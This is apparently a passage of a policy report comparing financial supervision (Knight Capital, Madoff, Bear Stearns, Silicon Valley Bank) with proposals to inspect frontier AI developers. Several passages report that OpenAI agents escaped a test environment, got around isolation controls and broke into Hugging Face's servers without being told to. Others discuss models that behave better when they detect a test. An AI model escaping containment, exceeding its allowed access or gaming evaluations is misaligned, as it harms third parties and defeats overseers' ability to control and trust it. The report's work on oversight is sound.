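An executive could certify narrower facts, for example that every agent with access to money has a spending limit, that the limit blocks payments automatically, and that no one can raise it without a named manager's approval. The executive could also certify that the company's register includes every large training run, and that the company ran the safety tests it promised and kept all the results.

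Even a narrow certificate signed in good faith can be wrong, as Knight's was, so its value depends on the testing behind it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic tests of a broker's controls as the basis for the chief executive's certification. An AI developer could attach to its certificate a list of its attempts to break each limit, with the dates and results. An examiner could then repeat a few of these attempts, perhaps by asking an agent in a test system to spend one euro more than its limit.

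Penalties for an AI developer's false or careless certificate would probably need to be larger than Knight's fine. Knight bore most of the loss from its own mistake, so it had a strong reason to test its controls even without a fine. If an AI developer's agents damaged other companies' systems, much of the loss could fall on those companies.

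## The Madoff examinations and what AI inspectors could check

In December 2008, Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York broker, confessed that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays existing investors with money from new ones. He had told clients that he was trading shares and options for them and sent them statements showing fictitious profits. Press reports put the fraud at $65 billion. Madoff also lied to his examiners and gave them false records. By contrast, nobody at Knight Capital was hiding its disconnected trading limit, so an examiner could have found it by asking for a demonstration.

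H. David Kotz, the SEC's Inspector General (its internal watchdog), spent more than eight months finding out why the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) summarizes the results for the Senate.

### Six warnings

Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff's investment business, some of them more than once.

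| Date | Source | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Information about an unregistered investment company | The company promised "100%" safe investments and placed all its clients' money through Madoff |
| 2000, 2001 and 2005 | A financial analyst | The 2005 version listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" |
| 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Nobody could reproduce Madoff's returns, and he might not be trading the options he claimed |
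| 2004 | Emails inside another firm, which SEC examiners came across | Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor | Madoff's firm was so secretive that the investor had withdrawn more than $5 million |
| 2006 and 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a client's money with his firm's, and kept two sets of records |

The 2004 emails show how much an outsider could work out from public information. The exchanges did not trade enough options for Madoff's strategy. Every option has a buyer and a seller, and the staff who wrote the emails could not imagine who would have traded that many with him privately. They were deciding whether to keep their own firm's money with him.

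The SEC responded to these warnings with three examinations and two investigations. In 1992 it suspected that the investment company was a Ponzi scheme and made sure its customers got their money back, but did not ask whether Madoff had taken that money from other clients. Two examinations in 2004 and 2005 focused mainly on front-running, trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from them. The investigation that began in 2006 followed the analyst's complaint, but the staff spent most of it on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures.

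Examiners and investigators caught Madoff in contradictions almost immediately, but they usually asked him to explain and accepted his answer. In May 2006, he attributed his returns to a perfect "gut feel" for the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*.

### The outside records

The simplest way to find out whether Madoff was trading was to check his records against a third party's. The Depository Trust Company (DTC), a clearing organization, keeps central records of the shares that brokers hold. An examiner who saw, say, $500 million of one company's shares on Madoff's client statements but almost none in DTC's records for his firm could have spotted the fraud without understanding his strategy.

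SEC staff came close to checking Madoff's claims with third parties several times. In 1992 they wanted the Depository Trust Company's (DTC's) records but got them from Madoff instead of from DTC. In a later examination, they drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, for trading data, but didn't send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In 2006 investigators drafted a letter to the European firms Madoff claimed to trade with, but decided not to send it.

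Two other requests did produce evidence. An assistant director wrote to the financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades, and it replied that his account had shown no activity in the period. The assistant director did not follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply. In the 2006 investigation, NASD told the staff that Madoff had no options positions on the date they had asked about, but the staff took no further steps.

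According to the ABA Journal, Madoff gave investigators his DTC account number in 2006 and assumed they would call DTC the following Monday to check it. "I thought it was the end, game over," he told the Inspector General's office.

Kotz concluded that proper follow-up at any time from June 1992 on could have uncovered the scheme. He found no evidence that bribes, personal relationships or pressure from senior officials had influenced the staff. The failed examinations also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had looked at his business, which reassured some of them.

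### Causes and reforms

Inexperience was one cause. The enforcement staff were confused about basic aspects of Madoff's business, and a reply showing no trades would alarm only someone who knew where real trades would have appeared. Kotz proposed training examiners in how shares change hands. He made 58 recommendations in all, according to International Business Times' *Madoff scandal prompts dozens of SEC reforms*. The SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)* describes how the SEC recruited more people from the industry and expanded its training.

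The examinations were also too narrow. They focused on front-running, which was not the main subject of any complaint in the table and is impossible for a firm that makes no trades. Kotz wanted supervisors to check the scope of each examination against the tip that prompted it, and to change the scope when important new facts emerged. The SEC had also not examined Madoff as an adviser after he registered in 2006, despite the complaints. It has since improved how it assesses risk when choosing firms to examine, and now gives priority to advisers it has never examined.

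Choosing firms by risk matters more when examiners can visit only a few. The SEC's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) shows that the agency examined between 14% and 16% of advisers each year from fiscal 2019 to 2024. The share fell to 13% in 2025, and the agency expected 9% in 2026, according to *The SEC's shrinking budget*. At 9% a year, the average adviser would wait about eleven years between examinations.

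The agency also lost about 12% of its staff through voluntary departure programs in fiscal 2025, according to the GAO, the congressional watchdog. Boujoukos, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers*, expect it to conduct more examinations by correspondence, without visiting the firm. These count toward the same percentages. An examiner can write to DTC from anywhere, so a remote examination could still catch a fraud like Madoff's, but only if the examiner seeks evidence from someone other than the firm.

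Poor communication caused some of the strangest mistakes. Two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time for much the same reasons, and neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff told one of the teams. The SEC later set out to build a central system for the hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals it receives each year, with software to look for links between them. If such a system had existed in 2005, a search for "Madoff" would probably have found the hedge fund manager's complaint, the emails and the analyst's warnings together.

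The SEC missed the fraud mainly because its staff trusted Madoff's own documents and explanations. Kotz recommended that examiners check a sample of trades or balances with outside parties whenever there was a specific allegation of fraud. Checks on clients' assets became a routine part of examinations. The SEC also changed its custody rule, which covers advisers who control their clients' money or securities. Many must now undergo a surprise inspection by an outside accountant every year, which costs $10,000 or more, according to American Banker's *SEC Custody Rules Anti-Madoff*. The rule exempts advisers who have custody only because they deduct fees from clients' accounts, and investment pools that have a suitable annual audit. The rule still depends on the accountant being honest, and Madoff's own accountant pleaded guilty to fraud in 2009. The SEC proposed a broader rule in 2023 but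 withdrew it in June 2025.

### Paying for tips

Investigators had turned down the analyst's offers of more evidence. In 2010, Congress gave people like him a financial incentive to come forward and gave the SEC a reason to take them seriously. If a tip leads to a case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay the tipster between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. The tipster doesn't have to be an employee, because the program also accepts original analysis by outsiders.

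By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers. The largest award was $279 million, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). The annual total fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. These totals may overstate the program's decline, because a few very large awards can dominate a year's total and the number of recipients hardly changed, from 47 in 2024 to 48 in 2025.

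Even with the program, staff still have to sort good tips from bad. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, of which two people sent roughly 12,000. But one whistleblower received about $2 million for alerting staff to a possible ongoing fraud at a firm that an examiner might not have visited for years.

Nobody knows how many frauds these reforms have prevented, because undetected frauds can't be counted. But the reforms address mistakes the SEC made, and the easiest of them, checking a sample of records with an outside party, would probably have been enough to expose Madoff.

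### Where an AI inspector could look

Some of an AI developer's claims concern events outside the company, and an inspector can often check these against records kept by an independent party like DTC. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An inspector who doubted OpenAI's account of the break-in could compare it with Hugging Face's server logs.

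Computing records are the most promising outside check on training. Suppose a cloud company's invoices show that a developer rented 50,000 chips for 90 days, and that each chip could do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together, the chips could have done about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time. If the developer's register of training runs lists a single run of 10^26 operations for that period, more than a third of that capacity is unaccounted for. The explanation might be innocent, such as failed experiments, idle chips or serving customers, but the inspector would know to ask about the gap and could request records from the software that assigned jobs to those chips.

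This works less well when a developer owns its data centers. An inspector could still get sales records from the chip maker and electricity readings from the power company, but these are much cruder than a cloud company's usage records. Computing records also can't show what a model learned, or whether a large run produced a dangerous model.

Checking a claim about how a model behaves requires testing the model, because there is no ledger to check it against. The result depends heavily on the access the testers get.

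| What the inspector does | What this could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the developer's test report | Contradictions, missing tests and weak methods | Invented or selectively reported results |
| Reruns the test through the interface that customers use | A score that does not hold up | A weak test, a substituted model, or a model that behaves better when it detects a test |
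| Tests with full access to the model and its training records | Abilities hidden by safeguards, or the wrong version of the model | Dangers that nobody thinks to test for, or knows how to |

Inspectors who only read a developer's safety report would repeat the mistake the SEC made with Madoff. Reading the report is still a useful first step. A careful reader of Madoff's claims could see that his options trading was impossible, and an inspector might notice from a safety report that the developer tested a model without the tools it will have when deployed.

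Rerunning a test can expose a false score with fairly little work. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed a simulated cyberattack in 2% of attempts, and an inspector makes 100 attempts and sees nine succeed. If the true rate were 2%, nine or more successes would occur by chance in only about one in 5,000 sets of 100 attempts. The developer may have lied, or the inspector may have used different settings. An inspector could choose a few tests at random after the developer had filed its results, so the developer would not know when filing which results would be checked.

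Rare failures are much harder to find this way. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, an inspector who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it. The inspector would need to run about 30,000 tasks to raise the chance to 95%.

Full access would let inspectors switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and train it further to reveal capabilities that tests might otherwise miss. They could also look inside the model for signs that it distinguishes tests from ordinary use, though such methods are still unreliable. And they could compare a hash of the model's files with a hash of the files that serve customers. Without that comparison, the developer could hand over a safer model than the one it sells, much as Madoff supplied the DTC records himself in 1992.

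Inspectors would need legal authority to insist on full access, even if they did all this on the developer's own systems to guard against theft. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that AI companies' voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory.

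Inspectors should also publish what they did and did not check. A developer could advertise a clean inspection, as Madoff did, even if the inspectors had only read its reports.

### Staff as an outside check

Employees can tell an inspector about a test the company ran and deleted, or one managers decided not to run. No computing record would show the reason for the decision. A frontier developer would also have more trouble than Madoff keeping a secret, because a large training run needs many engineers. Inspectors could interview several of them separately and compare their answers, rather than taking every question to the chief executive. But employees may own shares in the company or fear for their jobs, so what they tell inspectors depends partly on how well the law protects them.

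California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

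The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a contractor, or a data-center engineer who notices an unreported training run. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill from 2025, would also protect contractors and let people complain to the Department of Labor. The groups behind the September 2026 letter still listed whistleblower protections among the measures that deserved Congress's attention.

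Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward. Copying the SEC's percentages would not help much in California, where the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Even a 30% award would come to $300,000, which is small next to the shares a senior AI researcher might lose. A fixed award for information that prevents a serious accident would make more sense, because a prevented accident produces no fine to share.

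### The OpenAI dismissals

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had described reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization. On October 9, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details of what they had shared.

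*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, includes the researchers' account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly.

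Without the messages or the policies, an outsider can't tell which account is right. Either side could have a legitimate complaint, OpenAI if the researchers gave away secrets that METR did not need, and the researchers if OpenAI punished them for candor. An inspector who could read OpenAI's internal messages could learn much more.

SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is correct. METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, so telling METR something is not one of the kinds of report the law lists. This is a serious gap if outside evaluators are meant to do some of the work DTC could have done in the Madoff case. A law could close it by protecting staff who give an approved evaluator information relevant to its inquiry, while still letting companies punish anyone who passes on model files or unrelated trade secrets. The company and the evaluator should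 agree in writing, before the work starts, on what staff may share, and officials should be able to see that agreement.

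## The SEC's supervision of investment banks and proposals for examiners inside AI companies

SEC staff missed Madoff's fraud because they did not check whether his trades existed. Other SEC staff could see most of the main weaknesses at Bear Stearns, an investment bank that collapsed in March 2008, but did little about them. They belonged to a program that, from 2004 to 2008, gave the SEC a role close to that of a bank supervisor at five large investment banks. Several proposals from late 2026 would give officials a similar role at AI companies, and some would place them inside the companies.

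### A voluntary program for five banks

The SEC normally supervised a broker-dealer but not its parent company. A Wall Street group might own a registered broker-dealer and dozens of other businesses that traded derivatives or mortgages. The SEC had no general power to examine those other businesses, even though their losses could bring down the broker-dealer. In 2004 the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entity program, which extended its oversight to the whole group. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined.

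Investment banks joined the SEC's supervision program voluntarily. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC Office of Inspector General, gives two reasons why they did. First, joining let their brokerages replace the SEC's standard capital formula with a more favorable one based on mathematical models. Second, the European Union had begun to require foreign financial groups to show that a regulator at home supervised the whole group, and banks without such a regulator faced significant restrictions on their European business.

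In return, each bank let the SEC examine its parent company's books and filed regular reports on the group's finances. It also had to keep enough cash and other liquid assets to survive for a year without unsecured loans (loans not backed by collateral), and to hold capital worth at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts safe assets at less than their full value.

Suppose a bank owns $330 billion of assets, funded with $10 billion of its own capital and $320 billion of borrowing. Its leverage is 33 to 1, about the same as Bear Stearns's, and a 3% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out almost all of its capital. But if the rules treat those assets as only 30% as risky as an ordinary loan, the bank has $99 billion of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of just over 10%, which meets the capital requirement.

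The SEC had about 13 people monitoring the banks, in teams of three per bank, and another seven inspecting them. It admitted four of the five banks to the supervision program before its inspectors had finished checking them.

### What the SEC knew about Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns had less capital than several of the other banks and was less diversified, with a large share of its money in securities backed by home loans. In June 2007, two hedge funds it managed collapsed because of losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. In the week of March 10, 2008, rumors spread that the bank was short of cash, and its lenders stopped renewing their loans. By Sunday it had agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase, with financial support from the Federal Reserve.

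By its own figures, Bear Stearns met the program's capital requirements throughout that week. It had increased its liquid funds from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March. But the program assumed that a bank could always borrow against good collateral, and Bear Stearns's lenders refused to make even those loans.

Before Bear Stearns joined the SEC's supervision program, SEC staff knew that its mortgage holdings were growing and had passed the bank's internal limits. They also knew that its leverage was high and that its risk managers were short of staff, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and sat so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that the staff did not make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings or leverage, and missed opportunities to press it on the other problems. It also found no record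 of the staff and the bank discussing what would happen if the mortgage market froze while mortgages were going bad.

Albert Kyle, an economist the auditors hired, found no sign that the staff had required the bank to raise more capital before March 2008, or had informally pressed it to. The staff acted as though they had no mandate to ask for more while the bank's capital ratio stayed above 10%, the minimum that the SEC had meant as a safeguard.

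The auditors concluded that it was "undisputable that the CSE program failed to carry out its mission", but they did not try to show that better supervision would have saved the bank, and it might not have. If the staff had demanded more capital in the autumn of 2007, the bank would have had to raise it from investors who were already worried about mortgages. The bank could have met such demands much more easily in 2005 or 2006.

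### The dispute over leverage

According to a popular account, the 2004 program caused the financial crisis by letting the banks borrow far more. In August 2008, Lee Pickard, a former head of the SEC's trading and markets division, blamed the losses at Bear Stearns and other large brokers on inadequate capital and a lack of limits on debt. Before the program, one SEC test had limited a broker's debts to 15 times its net capital. Bear Stearns was leveraged 33 to 1 by the time it collapsed.

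The program did not remove a cap that had been holding the banks back. The limit of 15 applied only to the brokerage, while the ratio of 33 was for the whole group, whose leverage the SEC had never limited. The old rule also let a broker choose another test, based on what its customers owed it, and Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC's trading and markets division from 2006 to 2009, said the large brokers had used that test for decades. In 2009 the GAO showed that several of the banks had been at least as leveraged in 1998 as in 2006.

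A better criticism of the program is that the SEC set no leverage limit. In 2004 it gave the banks the capital treatment they wanted, and in return it could see each group's total borrowing and had a chance to limit it.

Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, closed the program on September 26, 2008. By then Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. In a statement published by the SEC, Cox wrote that "voluntary regulation does not work." He called the program flawed from the start because banks could leave whenever they liked, which weakened the SEC's authority over them. In July he had asked Congress for mandatory powers, including the power to set capital standards and make a failing bank sell parts of its business.

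Cox was right that a supervisor is in a weak position if a bank can dismiss it. But this only partly explains what happened, because the SEC never asked Bear Stearns to raise more capital. The program also had few staff and relied on a measure of risk that missed the danger. Making the program compulsory by law would not have fixed either problem.

### The Federal Reserve's dedicated teams

In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people for each of the largest bank groups, five to seven times as many as the SEC's teams of three. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, a 2015 study by Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes the work of the Federal Reserve's teams. Some members follow one line of business, such as lending to companies. Others follow one type of risk, such as a shortage of cash, across the whole bank. They spend most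 of their time reading internal reports, and plan a smaller number of detailed examinations each year.

The teams start by reviewing how the bank manages its risks, and examine the underlying data when an issue is very important or an answer looks wrong. For example, if a bank reports that it could lose at most $2 billion on its mortgages, the team might ask who built the model behind that figure and whether anyone had challenged it. If the answers were vague, the team could examine the model itself. A team member who had followed the bank for two years would also know if the figure had been $5 billion until a new manager arrived.

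Eisenbach and colleagues described what supervisors do but did not measure whether it worked. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser tried to measure it in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). Federal Reserve supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each of the Fed's 12 districts, so the economists compared banks that ranked among the largest in their district with banks of similar size that did not. The banks that received more attention made less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

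This is probably the best evidence that close supervision is worthwhile. But it concerns ordinary fluctuations in lending, and a study of this kind has little data on rare disasters.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology startups, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, the day the bank failed.

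The Federal Reserve published its review of the failure seven weeks later, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review found that supervisors were slow to see how vulnerable the bank was becoming and, when they found problems, did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

| Date | What supervisors did | What followed |
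|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Found serious weaknesses in how the bank planned for a shortage of cash | The bank was still working on them when it failed |
| May 2022 | Found that the board and risk managers were not doing their jobs adequately | The bank began a long program of improvements |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's rating for governance and began preparing an enforcement agreement | They had not finished the agreement by March 2023 |
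| November 2022 | Issued a formal finding on the risk from rising interest rates | The bank failed four months later |

Barr's review blamed part of the delay on how supervisors worked. They had come to feel they needed a great deal of evidence before acting, and they spent months gathering it and seeking agreement among themselves. The review also blamed a 2018 law and the looser rules and lighter approach that followed. The list of open findings is harder to dispute than these explanations. Some of Barr's colleagues disputed the second one, and Barr was reviewing an agency he helped to lead, though he had arrived only in July 2022.

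The bank had also failed its own tests of whether it could survive a cash shortage, and it responded partly by switching to more convenient assumptions. An AI developer whose model failed a safety test could similarly redefine what counts as a failure. Supervisors should therefore ask to see every change to a test along with the test's result.

One remedy is to make some consequences automatic. Under a 1991 law, US bank regulators must restrict a bank's growth and dividends once its capital falls below certain levels, so they do not first have to persuade the bank or each other. AI has no equivalent of a capital ratio, but a deadline could serve as a trigger. For example, if supervisors found that a developer's models were easy to steal and the developer had not fixed this within 90 days, the law could forbid it to start a larger training run until it fixed the problem. Supervisors could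 grant an extension, but they would have to sign it and give reasons, so somebody would be accountable for the delay.

### Stress tests and reviews across banks

Before 2008, supervisors mostly studied banks one at a time and paid too little attention to what the banks had in common. Suppose five banks each plan to raise cash in an emergency by selling mortgage bonds. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but if all five sell at once, the price collapses and none of the plans works.

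One response was a stress test in early 2009. The Federal Reserve and other agencies wrote a scenario for a severe recession, then estimated how much each of the 19 largest bank groups would lose in it and whether each would have enough capital left. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. Because every bank group faced the same scenario, officials and investors could compare the results. The Federal Reserve has run similar tests regularly since.

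Supervisors also began to do more "horizontal" reviews, in which one team examines the same subject at several banks. A team that has read eight banks' plans for a cash shortage will notice if one is much less detailed than the rest, even if that plan might have seemed normal on its own.

A stress test covers only the dangers its designers chose. Silicon Valley Bank was not due for its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024, but an earlier one might not have helped. The main scenario for 2022 assumed that short-term interest rates would stay close to zero, but the bank failed because rates rose.

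Stress tests may be even more useful for AI, where nobody has agreed on a safe level of risk. A supervisor could give every frontier developer the same exercise without warning. In one version, an agent with a stolen password starts copying a model's files at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The supervisor would measure how long staff took to notice and to find someone with the authority to cut off access. If four developers took ten minutes and a fifth took six hours, the supervisor would know where to look first, even without a standard for response times. The comparison would not reveal a problem if all five were too slow.

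Bank regulators, by contrast, have been scaling back supervision. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on banks' processes and paperwork. It had already announced plans to cut its Washington supervision and regulation staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting formal criticism mostly to problems that could cause material financial harm. The April 2026 guidance on bank models continued the trend.

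There is a case for these changes, because an examiner with 31 findings to follow up may neglect the two or three that could make the bank fail. But weak processes were among the first warnings at both Bear Stearns and Silicon Valley Bank, and they appeared before the losses. The Federal Reserve also relaxed its ratings in November 2025, so that a large bank can count as "well managed" with one deficient rating out of three, the same number of deficient ratings that Silicon Valley Bank had when it failed.

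In October 2025 the Federal Reserve also proposed to publish the models behind its stress tests and to invite public comment on the scenarios. Banks could then point out errors, but they could also learn which assets' risks the models underestimate. An AI supervisor should be more cautious about publishing the details of its tests, because a developer could train a model to pass them.

### The proposals for AI

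Wills's plan, the most general of these, would let supervisors delay or modify a release and influence the order in which developers release new capabilities, so that important institutions have time to prepare. For instance, if a new model were very good at finding flaws in software, a supervisor might let hospitals and power companies use it for a month before anyone else.

Other supporters of supervision stress that it should be continuous, with a separate team of supervisors for each company. Software would check frequent reports for unusual changes, while the team held regular meetings and investigated a few subjects in depth. The team might not need to be based at the company. US nuclear regulators station inspectors at every nuclear power plant because they have to look at pumps and valves, but most of an AI company's work can be examined remotely. UK bank supervisors generally don't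 work from the banks' offices either.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned policy paper, would put a team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to the company's models and facilities and review safeguards while the company was still building a model. The paper takes this idea from the supervision of large financial institutions and nuclear plants. It also points out that the Pentagon stations staff inside weapons contractors' factories instead of waiting for a weapon to misfire.

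Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican) and Don Beyer (Democrat) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft followed. The press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

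| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Control over release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | The government must approve each advanced model | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
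| Formal Republican backing | One sponsor | None | None |

Only the SAFE AI Act closely resembles bank supervision. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. The Commerce Department's AI testing center could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

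Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the emergency power would begin almost immediately. If the president signed the law in April 2027, most of it would apply from October 2028. For more than a year, the Commerce Secretary would therefore have the power to stop a model without the evaluators who could best advise on using that power. Congress could shorten the gap by letting the first evaluators start work within a few months, with full access but no new safety standards to enforce.

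The MONITOR Act is closer to the licensing of new drugs, and the FRONTIER Act relies least on federal rules. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups had asked Congress to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. The FRONTIER Act does not give the government that power.

### Why the law should not leave it to the companies

Some AI oversight is still voluntary in the way the investment-bank program was. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models in partnership with developers, and it writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not trying to mandate requirements for them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British law that include the lack of a legal right of access to models, controls on internal use, and a power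 to stop dangerous systems.

Voluntary arrangements can still be useful. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that AI companies accept outside oversight by contract while governments write laws. It concedes that a company could withdraw from the contract, or move the work abroad, if overseers tried to stop something worth years of effort. Investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers could make withdrawal harder by refusing to deal with a company that withdrew.

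The European rule on foreign financial groups put similar pressure on the five investment banks, and all of them joined the SEC's program. Outside pressure can therefore bring companies under supervision, but it does not give supervisors the power to give them orders. A contract for AI oversight should at least require a company to give notice, perhaps six months, before it withdraws, and let the overseers publish their concerns during that time.

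### Does the case for close supervision carry over?

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, because there are few frontier developers. Giving each of ten companies a large team of 20 would take 200 people. At $500,000 a year per person, including an unusually high government salary, the total would be $100 million a year. Financial supervisors often cover their costs with fees from the firms they supervise. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI.

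The speed of AI development is a reason for prompt action as well as for continuous supervision. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors worked on an enforcement agreement for about seven months, and in that time a frontier developer might train and release a new model.

The strongest reason for putting supervision inside AI companies is that some of the danger arises before models are released. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models internally, with safeguards reduced to measure the full extent of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around controls meant to isolate them and broke into both Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The AI Security Institute also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

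An approval required only before release, like the one in the MONITOR Act, would come too late for an accident like this. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have asked beforehand how the company isolated its tests and whether anyone had tried to break out. Those questions might have exposed the weakness, much as a demonstration would have exposed Knight's disconnected limit. But the evaluator could also have accepted the company's assurance that the controls were adequate, which OpenAI's engineers presumably believed.

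### Capture, and what to do about it

Supervisors who work closely with a company can be captured, meaning that they start to adopt its point of view. They may hope for a job there, or they may come to respect the people they meet every day and find it awkward to keep contradicting them. The second kind of capture is harder to prevent because it requires no dishonesty.

The New York Fed commissioned David Beim, a finance professor, to study its failures before the 2008 crisis. Staff told him that supervisors were too deferential to banks and that people hesitated to disagree with their superiors. A later dispute suggested that these problems might have continued. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her in 2012 when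 she refused. The New York Fed denied that it fired her because of the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in some of them her colleagues sounded reluctant to challenge the bank.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* lists remedies that financial and nuclear regulators have used or considered. Each would present some difficulty if applied to AI.

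| Remedy | How it would help | Difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Move supervisors to another company at least every five years | New people question what the old team took for granted | Five years is a very long time in AI, but faster rotation loses expertise |
| Make supervisors wait several years before joining a company they supervised | They have less reason to please a future employer | Fewer engineers would take the job |
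| Do more of the work away from the company's offices | Supervisors spend less time among the people they judge | The safest place to examine a secret model is on the company's premises |
| Examine the same issue at several companies | One team's leniency becomes visible | There are few companies, and their systems differ |
| Give more than one agency overlapping powers | A company would have to win over all of them | More people would hold the company's secrets |
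| Let outsiders review the supervisors' work | They can spot judgments that are too soft | The outsiders would need access to confidential material |
| Hire people with different views and assign one to argue against the team | Somebody has to voice the awkward objection | Colleagues may learn to ignore a critic who has to object |

Rotation would probably work best if team members moved at different times. If a third of a team changed companies every year, nobody would stay longer than three years, and the team would always include people who knew the company's systems. Rotation would also spread good practice, because supervisors would know how the developers they had previously supervised solved the same problems, though they would have to keep those developers' trade secrets.

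Cooling-off periods are a harder choice. US law already bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave the job, from working for a bank they examined. A ban of several years would better protect their independence, but it would be a serious sacrifice for an AI engineer, whose knowledge goes out of date quickly. A fair compromise might be to bar supervisors for two years from working for companies they supervised, and to pay them part of their salary during that time.

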